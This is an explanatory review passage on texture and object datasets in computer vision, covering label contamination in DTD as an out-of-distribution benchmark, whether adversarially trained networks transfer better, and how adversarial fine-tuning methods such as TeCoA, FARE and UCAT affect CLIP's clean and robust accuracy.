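De Paolis and colleagues sorted the pictures into 47 clusters by the similarity of their Gram matrices, without using any labels. They then calculated the mutual information between the clusters and DTD's classes, which measures how much knowing a picture's cluster reduces uncertainty about its class. A perfect match would give log₂ 47, or about 5.5 bits. The best network reached about 2.7 bits, usually in the deepest of the five layers they tested. Sorting the 47 classes without error into six or seven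 groups of equal size would provide about as much information.

They also tested whether networks that better match the visual system come closer to the human categories. They measured that match with Brain-Score, a set of tests that compare networks with brain recordings and with human behaviour in object recognition. They found no significant correlation. The correlation for the overall visual score was −0.13 (p = 0.68).

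From this, de Paolis and colleagues conclude that texture perception involves mechanisms that networks trained on objects do not usually capture. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the study tested only 12 networks. With that few, a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 in size to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link. The networks were also all conventional designs trained on the same collection.

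The figure of 2.7 bits also needs careful interpretation, because "human perception" here means DTD's key labels rather than a new experiment with people. Several of DTD's words can fit one picture, so even a person who sorted the pictures sensibly would not reproduce the 47 classes exactly. Clustering also uses every part of the Gram matrix to measure similarity, including parts that reflect colour or contrast. A classifier trained on labels could learn to ignore those parts, so a network can do better on the ordinary DTD test than its clusters suggest. Still, the result is a reason not to equate the "texture" in a style-transfer picture with what people mean by the word.

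### DTD as a collection of unfamiliar pictures

In out-of-distribution detection, DTD is called Textures. Researchers take a model trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and test whether a detector can separate ImageNet pictures from DTD pictures. The usual score is FPR95, here the share of DTD pictures the detector accepts when it is set to accept 95% of ImageNet pictures, so lower is better.

The test assumes that DTD pictures contain nothing from ImageNet's classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked this by inspecting 400 random pictures from each of several popular test sets. They counted a picture as unfamiliar only if it showed no object from any ImageNet class, even in the background. After they excluded unclear cases, 25.6% of their DTD sample showed such an object. The "striped" class, for instance, contains many zebras, which are an ImageNet class.

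Some of DTD's texture words match ImageNet classes. In 2022, Wang and colleagues removed four such classes, "bubbly", "honeycombed", "cobwebbed" and "spiralled", which correspond to ImageNet's bubble, honeycomb, spider web and spiral. Bitterwolf and colleagues still found known objects in 20.0% of the pictures they sampled from the remaining 43 classes. The four removed classes hold only 480 of DTD's 5,640 pictures (8.5%), so removing them could not have solved most of the problem.

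A detector can be marked wrong for correctly recognising an object in these pictures. Bitterwolf and colleagues give an example from another test set, a photograph of a flying fox with oranges in the background. A vision transformer recognised the oranges, which are an ImageNet class, and accepted the picture, which counted as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and therefore rejected the picture, which counted as correct.

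The effect on DTD scores is easy to calculate. Let q be the share of pictures with known objects, a the share of those that the detector accepts, and f the share of truly unfamiliar pictures that it accepts. The measured rate is

FPR95 = q × a + (1 − q) × f

Suppose a detector accepts 95% of the known objects in DTD, as it does with ImageNet pictures, and rejects everything else. It would score 24.3% (0.256 × 95% + 0.744 × 0%) despite making no mistakes on unfamiliar pictures. On the 43-class version, it would score 19.0%. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked only 400 pictures, so the true figure for the full dataset could be anywhere from about 20% to 28%.

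The same reasoning limits the area under the ROC curve, which here is the chance that a random ImageNet picture gets a higher familiarity score than a random DTD picture. If DTD pictures of known objects score like ordinary ImageNet pictures, the ImageNet picture will score higher in only half of the comparisons with them. The best possible area is then 0.744 + 0.256 × 0.5, or 87.2%, and 90.0% for the 43-class version.

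Neither figure is a hard limit. A detector that rejected every close-up of a pattern, including those of zebras, would have an FPR95 of 0% and look better than one that recognised the zebras.

### What recent scores on DTD measure

Researchers still use DTD this way. *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) reports an FPR95 of 57.34% for a common CLIP method that scores familiarity by the probability of the best-matching class name. If that method accepts 95% of the known objects, the formula implies that it also accepts about 44% of the truly unfamiliar pictures, so its poor result would mostly reflect real mistakes.

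In *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025) link CLIP's difficulty with DTD to how close DTD pictures lie to ImageNet pictures on a map of CLIP's image features. Some of this closeness may arise because DTD pictures show objects that are also in ImageNet. A picture of a honeycomb, for example, should lie near ImageNet's honeycombs.

Meza De la Jara and colleagues' own method averages CLIP's scores over several layers instead of using only the last. With the same version of CLIP, it lowered FPR95 on DTD from 57.34% to 25.51%, close to the ideal detector's 24.3%. But its area under the curve was 94.84%, well above the 87.2% that a detector can reach if it scores pictures of known objects the same way as ordinary ImageNet pictures, so the method must work differently. If a quarter of the test pictures contained known objects, the method must have ranked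 an ordinary ImageNet picture above one of these at least 80% of the time.

The method may therefore be responding to something in DTD's pictures other than the absence of ImageNet objects, perhaps that a pattern fills the frame. Its results on the other test sets fit this explanation. On SUN, a collection of scenes, FPR95 rose from 37.41% to 45.58%. About two-thirds of the method's average gain across four test sets came from DTD.

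The same question arises for DART, a detector that Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*. DART learns from the unlabelled test pictures as they arrive, in batches that are half familiar and half unfamiliar in the main experiments. It first makes a rough split using the model's confidence and averages the features of each group. It then scores each new picture by comparing its distance d_in to the familiar average with its distance d_out to the unfamiliar one:

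score = 1 − d_in / (d_in + d_out)

A picture at distance 2 from the familiar average and 6 from the unfamiliar one scores 0.75. After each batch, DART updates both averages.

With CLIP as the underlying model, DART's average FPR95 over five unfamiliar datasets, including DTD, was 1.40%. Its rate on DTD was therefore at most 7%, even if it made no errors on the other four. If 25.6% of DTD pictures contain known objects, as Bitterwolf and colleagues report, DART must have rejected at least 73% of those pictures while accepting 95% of ImageNet's own. It was very good at telling the two datasets apart, which is a different skill from noticing that an object is unknown.

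Lee and colleagues also ran DART with ResNet-50 on a mixture of all five unfamiliar datasets, and the area under the curve fell to 68.08%. They consider such a mixture unrealistic because a camera in one place captures a limited range of unfamiliar things. That may be true of some uses, but the drop means that DART's high scores depend on unfamiliar pictures that resemble one another.

### Detectors that learn to recognise DTD

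In *Dataset identity, not novelty* (October 2026), Lee and Kang measure how much of a detector's apparent skill comes from recognising a particular dataset. They test on all 5,640 DTD pictures, including those with known objects. They also test on NINCO, which has about 5,900 pictures in 64 classes that Bitterwolf and colleagues checked one by one for ImageNet objects. Four of NINCO's classes come from Caltech-101.

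Lee and Kang studied detectors that learn from examples of unfamiliar pictures. They trained one version of each detector on half of DTD and another on four other unfamiliar datasets without DTD, then tested both on the remaining half of DTD. Neither version was trained on the test pictures, so the difference between their scores measures the benefit of training on other pictures from DTD.

A simple linear detector that used all of an ImageNet network's features had an area under the curve on DTD about 7 points higher when it had trained on DTD than when it had not. The difference looks more serious in FPR95, the share of unfamiliar pictures the detector accepts when it is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Averaged over five unfamiliar datasets, including DTD and NINCO, FPR95 was 4.98% when the detector had trained on other pictures from the test dataset and 35.32% when it had not. Anyone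 who relied on the lower figure when installing the detector would find that it accepted about seven times as many unfamiliar pictures as expected.

To find the cause, Lee and Kang gave detectors the distances from each picture to the average picture of every ImageNet class. One version listed the distances in a fixed order, so a detector could learn which classes DTD pictures tend to lie near. The other sorted them from smallest to largest, which kept the same numbers but hid which class each belonged to. After both lists were compressed to 13 values, training on DTD raised the area under the curve by 16.7 points with the fixed order and 3.6 points with the sorted one.

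The fixed-order gain on DTD was the largest of the five datasets. One possible reason is that DTD's honeycombs, bubbles and spider webs resemble the ImageNet classes of the same name, which would make DTD easy to identify.

Lee and Kang explain the gap geometrically. Let Δ be the displacement from the average familiar picture to the average DTD picture, and θ the angle between Δ and the average displacement of the other unfamiliar datasets. For a linear detector, the predicted gap is

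gap = ‖Δ‖ × (1 − cos θ)

measured on a scale of how well the detector separates the two groups. If DTD lay in the same direction as the other datasets, θ would be 0 and training on DTD would bring no special advantage. For detectors that could tell which classes a picture was near, the average cosine was 0.42. For those that could not, it was 0.91. At equal displacement, the gap is then more than six times as large for the detectors with access to the classes (0.58 against 0.09).

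Many researchers tune a single number in a detector on one designated validation dataset before testing the detector on others. Lee and Kang found that this changed the average area under the curve on ImageNet by only 0.02 points compared with tuning on the other datasets.

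## Do models trained to resist attacks transfer better to these datasets?

Geirhos and colleagues changed what a network learns by repainting its training pictures. Adversarial training also changes what a network learns, but it alters each picture in whatever way misleads the network most. Salman and colleagues found that networks trained adversarially on ImageNet can be a better starting point for new tasks. *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, by Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020), reported the same finding at about the same time.

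Both groups measured clean accuracy on the new dataset, so a gain does not show that the adapted model resists attacks. Clean accuracy and resistance can move in opposite directions. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* reports that a vision transformer's clean accuracy on Caltech-256 rose quickly to about 90%, while its accuracy under attack peaked at about 25% and then fell to about 10%.

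### The adversarial training objective

Standard training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training pictures small. Adversarial training, which Salman and colleagues take from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), looks for weights that keep the loss small even on the worst nearby version of each picture:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

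The inner maximum is the attacker's search for the change δ, within the budget ε, that most raises the loss L on a picture x with label y. The length ‖δ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. The outer minimum picks the weights that make this worst-case loss smallest on average. When ε = 0, the attacker can't change the picture, so the formula becomes standard training.

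Salman and colleagues approximated the maximum for each batch of pictures with three attack steps, each of length 2ε/3, and then updated the weights using the altered pictures in place of the originals.

The budgets are small. A colour picture 224 pixels wide and high has 150,528 pixel values. If these run from 0 to 1 and the attacker spreads the change evenly, each value moves by ε/√150,528, or about ε/388. That is about two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file at ε = 3, and less than a hundredth of a step at ε = 0.01.

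### Why it could harm or help transfer

Suppose a network can recognise a class by its outline, which gives the right answer 90% of the time, or by a fine pattern in the fur, which is right 97% of the time. An attacker needs a change of length 10 to reverse the outline, but only 0.5 to reverse the fur pattern. Standard training favours the fur pattern because it is more accurate. An attacker limited to changes of length ε = 1 can reverse the fur pattern but not the outline, so adversarial training favours the outline, although this lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

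This could harm transfer if the new task depends on the fur. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ImageNet, and networks with higher ImageNet accuracy usually transfer better. The ImageNet accuracy of Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50 fell from 75.80% at ε = 0 to 56.13% at ε = 5. More data may not prevent this loss. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) shows that, for simplified transformers and artificial data, adversarial pretraining can lower clean accuracy even when the data are unlimited.

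But the fur pattern may be peculiar to ImageNet's pictures, in which case the outline is more useful to have learned. Salman and colleagues also cite Engstrom and colleagues (2019), who could roughly reconstruct a picture from an attack-resistant network's features but not from a standard network's. Engstrom and colleagues suggested that a network forced to ignore changes that people ignore will develop features more like those people use.

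### The 2020 comparison on 12 datasets

Salman and colleagues trained ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and two wider versions of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, both without attacks and at each of nine attack budgets from 0.01 to 5. They adapted the networks to 12 datasets by linear probing and by fine-tuning. For each dataset, they searched for the best network, learning rate and budget, then averaged ten trials with those settings. The scores below are mean per-class accuracy for Caltech-101 and Pets, and plain accuracy for DTD.

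| | Caltech-101 | Pets | DTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, attack-resistant | 92.54% | 92.08% | 70.38% |
| Linear probe, standard | 90.01% | 91.92% | 70.32% |
| Fine-tuning, attack-resistant | 95.67% | 94.36% | 77.05% |
| Fine-tuning, standard | 94.85% | 94.43% | 76.11% |

With linear probes, the attack-resistant networks had the higher average on all 12 datasets, but only barely on Pets and DTD. The largest gains were on CIFAR-10, from 81.29% to 95.50%, and CIFAR-100, from 60.08% to 81.16%. With fine-tuning, they led on nine datasets, tied on one and trailed slightly on Pets and Flowers. The gains on Caltech-101 and DTD were statistically significant across the ten trials, but the difference on Pets was not.

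In these probes, the researchers kept the weights fixed but let the running averages used to normalise the network's internal signals update, so the features were not strictly fixed. Both kinds of network had this advantage, though it could have helped one more than the other.

### Does choosing the best budget explain the gains?

The search gave the attack-resistant networks more chances to do well, because nine budgets and four network designs make 36 candidates, compared with four standard networks. To guard against luck, Salman and colleagues chose ε with one set of random seeds and reported results from another. An advantage that came only from a lucky training run of the classifier should disappear in the new runs.

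Chance can still affect the results when the trials use new seeds. The ten trials repeat the adaptation to the new dataset but apparently not the ImageNet training, so a network that happened to turn out well would keep its advantage in all ten. The researchers list only training and test images for each dataset, so they seem to have chosen the settings on the test images. A network that happens to suit those images will still suit them when the seed changes.

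To estimate how large this effect could be, suppose that all the networks are equally good and their scores differ only by independent chance, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The best of four would then score about 0.5 points above the average, and the best of 36 about 1.1 points above it. The attack-resistant group would appear to lead by about half a point without being any better. This lead is larger than the group's probe gains of 0.16 points on Pets and 0.06 on DTD, but far smaller than its gain of 2.53 points on Caltech-101.

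Attack-resistant networks had the most consistent advantage on Caltech-101, where the best attack-resistant probe beat the standard one in all four network designs, by 1.7 to 3.4 points. On DTD, the standard network was best in two of the four designs. On Pets, it was best in one, and the attack-resistant networks led by no more than 0.35 points in the other three.

The results for the widest network also need some caution. Its ImageNet accuracy was almost the same at ε = 0 and ε = 0.01 (77.91% and 78.02%), yet its probe accuracy rose from 89.34% to 92.20% on Caltech-101 and from 79.81% to 89.90% on CIFAR-10. In the next-widest network, the same step slightly lowered both probe scores. Changes of less than a hundredth of a brightness step can hardly have taught the network much about resisting attacks, so the widest standard network may simply transfer poorly. This matters because the widest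 design gave the highest attack-resistant probe scores on all three datasets. A poor standard network at that width could also exaggerate another of the researchers' findings, that attack-resistant networks keep improving with width while standard ones level off.

### The cost of a large budget

A large ε lowered accuracy on all three datasets. These are the linear probe results for ResNet-50:

| Budget ε | Caltech-101 | Pets | DTD |
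|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 88.95% | 90.92% | 68.14% |
| 0.03 | 89.79% | 91.27% | 67.52% |
| 0.25 | 90.48% | 90.48% | 66.03% |
| 1 | 91.07% | 87.84% | 63.97% |
| 3 | 87.43% | 82.54% | 59.59% |
| 5 | 84.35% | 76.69% | 57.68% |

Between ε = 0 and ε = 5, accuracy fell by 14.2 points on Pets, 10.5 on DTD and 4.6 on Caltech-101. Fine-tuning reduced the drop, presumably because the network could relearn some of the detail it had been trained to ignore. Fine-tuned ResNet-50 fell from 93.49% to 88.13% on Pets and from 75.09% to 70.02% on DTD.

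Whether adversarial training looks useful therefore depends on the budget. Salman and colleagues also fine-tuned six other network designs, including DenseNet and MobileNet, at a single budget of ε = 3. The attack-resistant version was worse for all six designs on Pets and for five of them on Caltech-101.

### The granularity hypothesis

The best budget (ε) was 1 or more for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for most of the other datasets. Salman and colleagues suggest that the best ε depends on a dataset's granularity, or how small the differences between its classes are. If telling two breeds apart requires small details, a network trained to ignore small changes will miss them.

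They illustrate this with an imaginary dataset in which one pixel determines the class. That pixel is 0 in one class and δ in the other, and every other pixel is 0. A standard network could separate the classes however small δ is. A network trained to ignore changes of length ε should fail to separate them whenever δ is smaller than ε. At δ = 0.5, for example, a network trained with ε = 0.1 could still separate the classes, but one trained with ε = 1 could not.

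Picture size affects this comparison. Researchers enlarge CIFAR pictures from 32 pixels wide to about 224 before giving them to an ImageNet network, so each original pixel becomes a block of roughly 7 × 7, or 49, pixels. A difference of δ in one original pixel then has length √49 × δ = 7δ, so a larger attack budget is less likely to hide it.

Salman and colleagues tested the idea by shrinking the pictures in all 12 datasets to 32 × 32 pixels and enlarging them again. The table compares linear-probe results for the standard ResNet-50 and the best attack-resistant one.

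| | Original, standard | Original, best ε | Shrunk, standard | Shrunk, best ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | 88.95% | 91.07% (ε = 1) | 56.55% | 78.86% (ε = 3) |
| Pets | 90.92% | 91.27% (ε = 0.03) | 53.98% | 70.16% (ε = 1) |
| DTD | 68.14% | 70.21% (ε = 0.01) | 41.28% | 44.26% (ε = 5) |

Shrinking the images raised the best budget on all three datasets and greatly increased the gain on Caltech-101 and Pets. The breeds in Pets are the same in both versions, so the best budget depends on the level of detail in the images as well as the similarity of the classes.

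The test does not establish why. Pictures enlarged from 32 pixels are blurrier than those in ImageNet, and a standard network may fail because it relies on fine detail that they lack. An attack-resistant network, which learned to depend less on such detail, would be less affected. If so, the best ε need not depend on how small the differences between classes are. Salman and colleagues call resolution a crude stand-in for granularity and do not treat the evidence as final.

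### Small pictures, shape and texture

Utrera and colleagues tested whether attack-resistant networks learn new tasks from fewer images. They fine-tuned one standard ResNet-50 and three attack-resistant ones on 100 to 25,600 images from six datasets, varying the number of layers they tuned, to produce 14,400 models. The network trained at ε = 3 beat the standard one on all six datasets, especially with few training images.

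That result may not carry over to few-shot use on Pets or DTD, because the six datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and four collections of digits, characters and clothing, all with very small pictures. Salman and colleagues' shrinking test suggests that attack-resistant networks have their largest advantage under these conditions.

Utrera and colleagues tested networks on Caltech-101 pictures with fine detail removed. When they reduced the pictures to 32 × 32, the attack-resistant network scored 83.7% and the standard one 79.1%. When they filtered out the finest detail instead, the scores were 85.3% and 80.7%. In Salman and colleagues' tests of fine-tuned ResNet-50s, the advantage depended on resolution. At ε = 3, the attack-resistant network scored higher than the standard one on shrunken Caltech-101 pictures (85.88% to 82.18%), but lower on the originals (91.79% to 93.42%).

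Utrera and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes networks rely more on shape and less on texture, and that this affects how well they transfer. In their tests on Stylized-ImageNet, Geirhos and colleagues' set of repainted photographs, the attack-resistant network scored 20.1% and the standard one 11.4%, both without further training.

Salman and colleagues found that attack-resistant networks transferred better than networks trained on Stylized-ImageNet, whose repainted images discourage reliance on texture, on every dataset they compared. This is evidence that avoiding texture is not the main reason attack-resistant networks transfer better, and that resistance to small changes has some further benefit. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of texture, because repainting also changes colours and adds brushstrokes that ordinary photographs lack. The researchers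 could also choose a favourable ε for each dataset, while Stylized-ImageNet has no similar setting to adjust.

Making a network less sensitive to small changes in general may improve transfer, even without adversarial training. Utrera and colleagues trained another network on pictures with random noise, and it also transferred better than the standard one, though the gain was smaller than with adversarial training.

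Evidence is mixed on whether training a network to resist attacks makes its features more human-like. Utrera and colleagues estimated which training picture most influenced a network's answer to each CIFAR-10 test picture. The two pictures had the same label in 78.6% of cases for the attack-resistant network and 55.1% for the standard one. But *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), which examines newer attack-resistant ImageNet classifiers, argues that resistance to attacks does not guarantee that a network sorts pictures as people do. Better transfer could come from features that are useful without being human-like.

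### CLIP and newer transformers

CLIP usually loses clean accuracy when researchers train it to resist attacks. In *AgC* (2026), fine-tuning a ResNet-50 version of CLIP with TeCoA, a common adversarial method, lowered zero-shot accuracy from 85.9% to 78.3% on Caltech-101, from 83.6% to 76.0% on Pets and from 40.4% to 26.2% on DTD. In *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025), six adversarially fine-tuned versions of CLIP scored between 17.29% and 31.97% on DTD, compared with 40.43% for the original. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) also found some loss of clean accuracy across 13 datasets.

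Adversarial fine-tuning lowered CLIP's accuracy even on CIFAR-10, where the 2020 gains were among the largest. In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025), three such methods reduced it from 85.12% to between 64.61% and 74.44%. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced it only to 84.90%, so the attacks used in training probably caused most of the drop.

These results do not contradict the 2020 studies, because the designs differ in two ways. Salman and colleagues trained their networks against attacks from the start, while the CLIP researchers altered a model already trained on hundreds of millions of pictures. Salman and colleagues also trained a new classifier on labelled images from each dataset. Zero-shot CLIP has no such classifier, so part of its drop in accuracy may come from a weaker match between image features and class names, as with unlearning.

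The benefit does extend to large pretrained models on at least one task. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) tested how well models match people's judgments of which of two pictures looks more like a third. Attack-resistant versions of CLIP did 3 to 7% better than the originals on unaltered pictures, and attack-resistant versions of DINO, a model trained without labels, also improved. Ignoring fine detail may help a model judge similarity but make it worse at naming a breed.

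Other researchers have recently trained models against attacks during adaptation. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned standard models, including transformers, on attacked pictures from five datasets. They limited how much each pixel value could change, rather than the total length of the change. With a limit of 4/255, or four brightness steps, the two transformers they examined most closely had clean accuracy at least 10% lower than after ordinary fine-tuning. The loss was smaller on Caltech-256, which contains varied objects, than on a dataset of aircraft models, which look alike.

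The attacks delayed learning of the new task. Training without attacks at first and then gradually raising the limit on their strength reduced the damage. On Caltech-256, a CLIP transformer's clean accuracy was 31.91% with a constant limit and 74.83% with a rising one. On Stanford Dogs, the corresponding figures were 7.89% and 63.17%. A poor clean score after adversarial training can therefore reflect the training schedule as well as an unavoidable conflict between accuracy and resistance.

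*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 40 pretrained models, five of them attack-resistant, after adversarial adaptation to six datasets. Attack-resistant pretraining worked best when computing power for adaptation was scarce, but its benefit was limited in larger models. Salman and colleagues had found larger gains in wider networks. The two findings are not directly comparable because the newer study averages accuracy over clean, attacked and otherwise disturbed images.

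No one appears to have repeated the 2020 comparison with current transformers. A fair repeat would train matching models on the same images, with and without attacks, and fit both to unaltered images from Pets and DTD. It would also choose ε on separate validation images and repeat the pretraining so that the result did not depend on a single run.

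## Does resistance to attacks carry over to these datasets?

Salman and colleagues measured how adversarial pretraining affects clean accuracy on a new dataset. To find out whether the adapted model also resists attacks on that dataset, researchers have to measure its accuracy on attacked test images.

Some resistance carries over to Caltech-101 when CLIP is trained against attacks on another dataset. Without such training, it has almost none. In *Diversifying Counterattacks*, the original CLIP classified 85.69% of unaltered Caltech-101 pictures correctly but only 0.60% of attacked ones, although the attack changed each pixel value by at most 4/255. Another version was trained with TeCoA to resist such attacks on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small pictures from 200 of ImageNet's classes. It classified 21.41% of the attacked Caltech-101 pictures correctly, but its accuracy on unaltered ones fell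 to 64.41%.

### How researchers measure robust accuracy

Most work on CLIP limits the change to each pixel value separately:

‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ| ≤ ε

A budget of 1/255 lets an attack change each value by at most one brightness step. Salman and colleagues instead limited the Euclidean length of the whole change. An attack that uses its full budget on all 150,528 values of a picture makes a change of length about 1.5 at 1/255 and 6.1 at 4/255, so the larger budget allows changes slightly longer than the largest in that study.

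The attacker usually knows the model's weights. Researchers run either projected gradient descent (PGD) for a fixed number of steps or AutoAttack, a standard suite of several attacks. A picture counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly after every attack in the test. For each failure, an attack has found an altered picture that the model gets wrong, but the attacks can miss such a picture even when one exists. True robust accuracy on the same images can therefore be lower than the reported figure but not higher.

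Accuracy under attack depends heavily on the strength of the attack. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* reports that undefended CLIP scored 14.67% on Caltech-101 against ten-step PGD with a perturbation limit of 1/255. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (Lu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports 5.65% against 100-step PGD and 0.10% against AutoAttack. Accuracy on unattacked images was about 85% in both papers, so the attacks probably account for most of the difference.

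The same thing happened when Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, attacked LLaVA, a chat system that uses CLIP's image network, to make it output particular sentences. At 2/255, a 500-step search succeeded 59.3% of the time and a 10,000-step search succeeded every time.

Strong attacks take a lot of computation, so Schlarmann and colleagues attacked only 1,000 images per dataset and used the first two attacks in AutoAttack. That is about 27 images per breed in Pets and 21 per texture in DTD. For accuracy over all 1,000 images, the standard error is about 1.6 points when accuracy is 50%. They measured clean accuracy on all the images in each dataset, so part of any gap between clean and robust accuracy may come from using different sets of images.

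A robust accuracy figure applies only to the size and type of image change used in the test. One of Schlarmann and colleagues' models, trained against changes of up to 2/255, scored 68.3% on Pets images attacked at that strength but 27.9% at 4/255. Neither figure measures accuracy when a sticker covers part of the animal, or under ordinary problems such as bad light.

Keeping a system's weights secret may not protect it if it uses a public version of CLIP. Schlarmann and colleagues altered pictures to mislead one captioning system and then gave them to LLaVA, which uses the same CLIP image network but a different language model. LLaVA's caption quality score fell from 115.5 on unaltered pictures to 25.5 on the altered ones.

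### What TeCoA and FARE train CLIP to do

Mao and colleagues proposed TeCoA in 2022. It trains CLIP's image network on attacked pictures and leaves the text network fixed. Let f(z) be the image vector of an altered picture z, and w_y the text vector of the correct class. TeCoA looks for the image network that minimises

Σ max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of −log [ exp(cos(f(z), w_y)/τ) / Σₖ exp(cos(f(z), wₖ)/τ) ]

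where the outer sum runs over the training pictures x. This is the min-max objective of adversarial training, applied to CLIP's own class probabilities. For a photograph of a beagle, it pulls the most damaging altered version towards the text vector for "beagle" and away from the vectors of the other class names.

Schlarmann and colleagues point out two weaknesses in the objective. It uses only the class names of the training set, so it does nothing to preserve the match between pictures and other words, such as "blotchy". It also ignores the length of the image vector, because cosine similarity depends only on direction. Changes in length do not affect zero-shot classification, but they can harm systems such as LLaVA that use the vector at its original length.

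Their own method, FARE, needs neither labels nor class names. It keeps a frozen copy f₀ of the original image network and minimises

Σ max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖f(z) − f₀(x)‖²

The altered beagle image should therefore get almost the same vector that the original CLIP gave the unaltered one. If it does, its similarity to every text vector also stays nearly the same. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that when an image vector moves a distance d from f₀(x), its cosine similarity to any text vector changes by at most 2d/‖f₀(x)‖.

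For example, if a vector of length 20 moves by 0.5, no similarity can change by more than 0.05. The best class's similarity could fall by 0.05 while another class's rises by 0.05, so the model's answer is certain to stay the same only if the best class leads by more than 0.10. A lead of 0.02, as in the invented example of the Siamese and the Birman, would be too small to guarantee this.

Schlarmann and colleagues measured how far TeCoA and FARE moved the image vectors of 500 ImageNet pictures from their original positions. For models trained at 4/255, the average squared distance on unaltered pictures was 292.7 with TeCoA and 47.6 with FARE. On attacked pictures, the distance was 335.0 with TeCoA, 81.9 with FARE and 903.8 with undefended CLIP.

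FARE preserved more clean accuracy than TeCoA. With CLIP's ViT-L/14 and training at 4/255, FARE scored 84.7% on Caltech-101, 87.1% on Pets and 43.8% on DTD, compared with 78.4%, 76.1% and 38.0% for TeCoA. The two were closer under attack at 4/255. FARE led 64.1% to 60.9% on Caltech-101 and 17.3% to 16.4% on DTD, but TeCoA led 55.2% to 50.7% on Pets. At 2/255, FARE also led on Pets.

High resistance on the training dataset does not necessarily carry over to other datasets. Schlarmann and colleagues also trained the smaller ViT-B/32 version on ImageNet at 1/255. TeCoA's robust accuracy on ImageNet was 53.2%, about 20 points above FARE's 32.9%, but averaged over 13 other datasets, including Caltech-101, Pets and DTD, the two were almost equal at 38.2% and 38.0%.

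### Later methods and stronger attacks

Later researchers have tried to keep more of CLIP's clean accuracy without giving up resistance. PMG-AFT adds terms to TeCoA's objective that use the original CLIP as a guide. Lu and colleagues designed UCAT to correct the model's confidence as well. They found that CLIP is often more confident about attacked pictures than about clean ones, even though it gets most attacked pictures wrong.

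CLIP's class probabilities depend only on the differences between its similarities, so they can hide part of an attack's effect. UCAT therefore gives each class k an amount of evidence:

αₖ = exp((cos(f, wₖ) + 1) / 0.07)

UCAT treats the αₖ as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how likely different sets of class probabilities are. If an attack lowers every similarity by 0.1, the class probabilities stay the same, but each αₖ shrinks by a factor of exp(0.1/0.07), or about 4.2. UCAT adds a penalty to TeCoA's objective for differences between the distributions for the attacked and unaltered pictures, in both the total evidence and its division among the classes.

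Lu and colleagues compared the Dirichlet penalty with one that penalises differences in the ordinary probabilities. Over 16 datasets, adding the ordinary penalty to TeCoA raised average clean accuracy by about one point and accuracy under AutoAttack by at most 0.4 points. The Dirichlet penalty mainly improved clean accuracy, which rose by 10.3 points, while accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 1.8 points.

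The table gives their results with ViT-B/32. All the defended models were trained on Tiny ImageNet with a budget of 1/255, and the attacks used the same budget. Each cell shows percentage accuracy on clean images, under 100-step PGD and under AutoAttack.

| | Caltech-101 | Pets | DTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, undefended | 85.3 / 5.7 / 0.1 | 87.4 / 0.6 / 0.0 | 40.6 / 2.2 / 0.2 |
| TeCoA | 72.2 / 56.0 / 55.0 | 61.3 / 37.8 / 36.6 | 25.0 / 18.3 / 17.3 |
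| FARE | 78.2 / 33.2 / 10.3 | 81.0 / 10.9 / 0.9 | 23.1 / 5.8 / 1.9 |
| PMG-AFT | 82.5 / 61.1 / 44.9 | 79.4 / 44.6 / 18.9 | 32.5 / 20.1 / 3.1 |
| UCAT | 82.4 / 65.3 / 63.7 | 74.2 / 45.1 / 44.0 | 31.9 / 19.5 / 18.1 |

The ranking of PMG-AFT and TeCoA depends on the attack, so testing only with PGD would favor the less robust method. Under PGD, PMG-AFT beats TeCoA on all three datasets and has the highest score on DTD. Under AutoAttack, PMG-AFT scores below TeCoA on all three and drops to 3.1% on DTD, while TeCoA scores only about one point lower than it does under PGD.

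The FARE row understates how robust FARE can be. Lu and colleagues' version averaged 2.3% under AutoAttack across all 16 datasets. Schlarmann and colleagues' own ViT-B/32 version, also trained at 1/255, averaged 38.0% on their 13 datasets against two of AutoAttack's attacks. The datasets and attacks differ slightly, but hardly enough to explain such a gap, which is probably due more to training. Schlarmann and colleagues trained on ImageNet with ten attack steps per image, whereas Lu and colleagues used Tiny ImageNet and two steps.

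Under AutoAttack, UCAT leads TeCoA by 8.8 points on Caltech-101 and 7.4 on Pets, but by 0.9 on DTD, which is about one standard error for a test set of 1,880 images. Lu and colleagues report undefended CLIP's average under AutoAttack as 0.51% in one comparison and 5.58% in another, apparently for the same model and budget, so their baseline needs some caution.

### Why the three datasets differ

Every defended model in the table does best on Caltech-101, even though its roughly one hundred classes give an attacker more wrong answers to aim for than the other two datasets do. The similarity between the correct class and the closest wrong one seems to matter more than the number of classes, since on Pets the attacker only has to make the model mistake one breed for a similar one.

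In DTD, several words can fit the same picture, so an attack can succeed even when the model's new answer is reasonable. For example, an attack might change the answer from "veined" to "cracked" for a picture of marble that is both.

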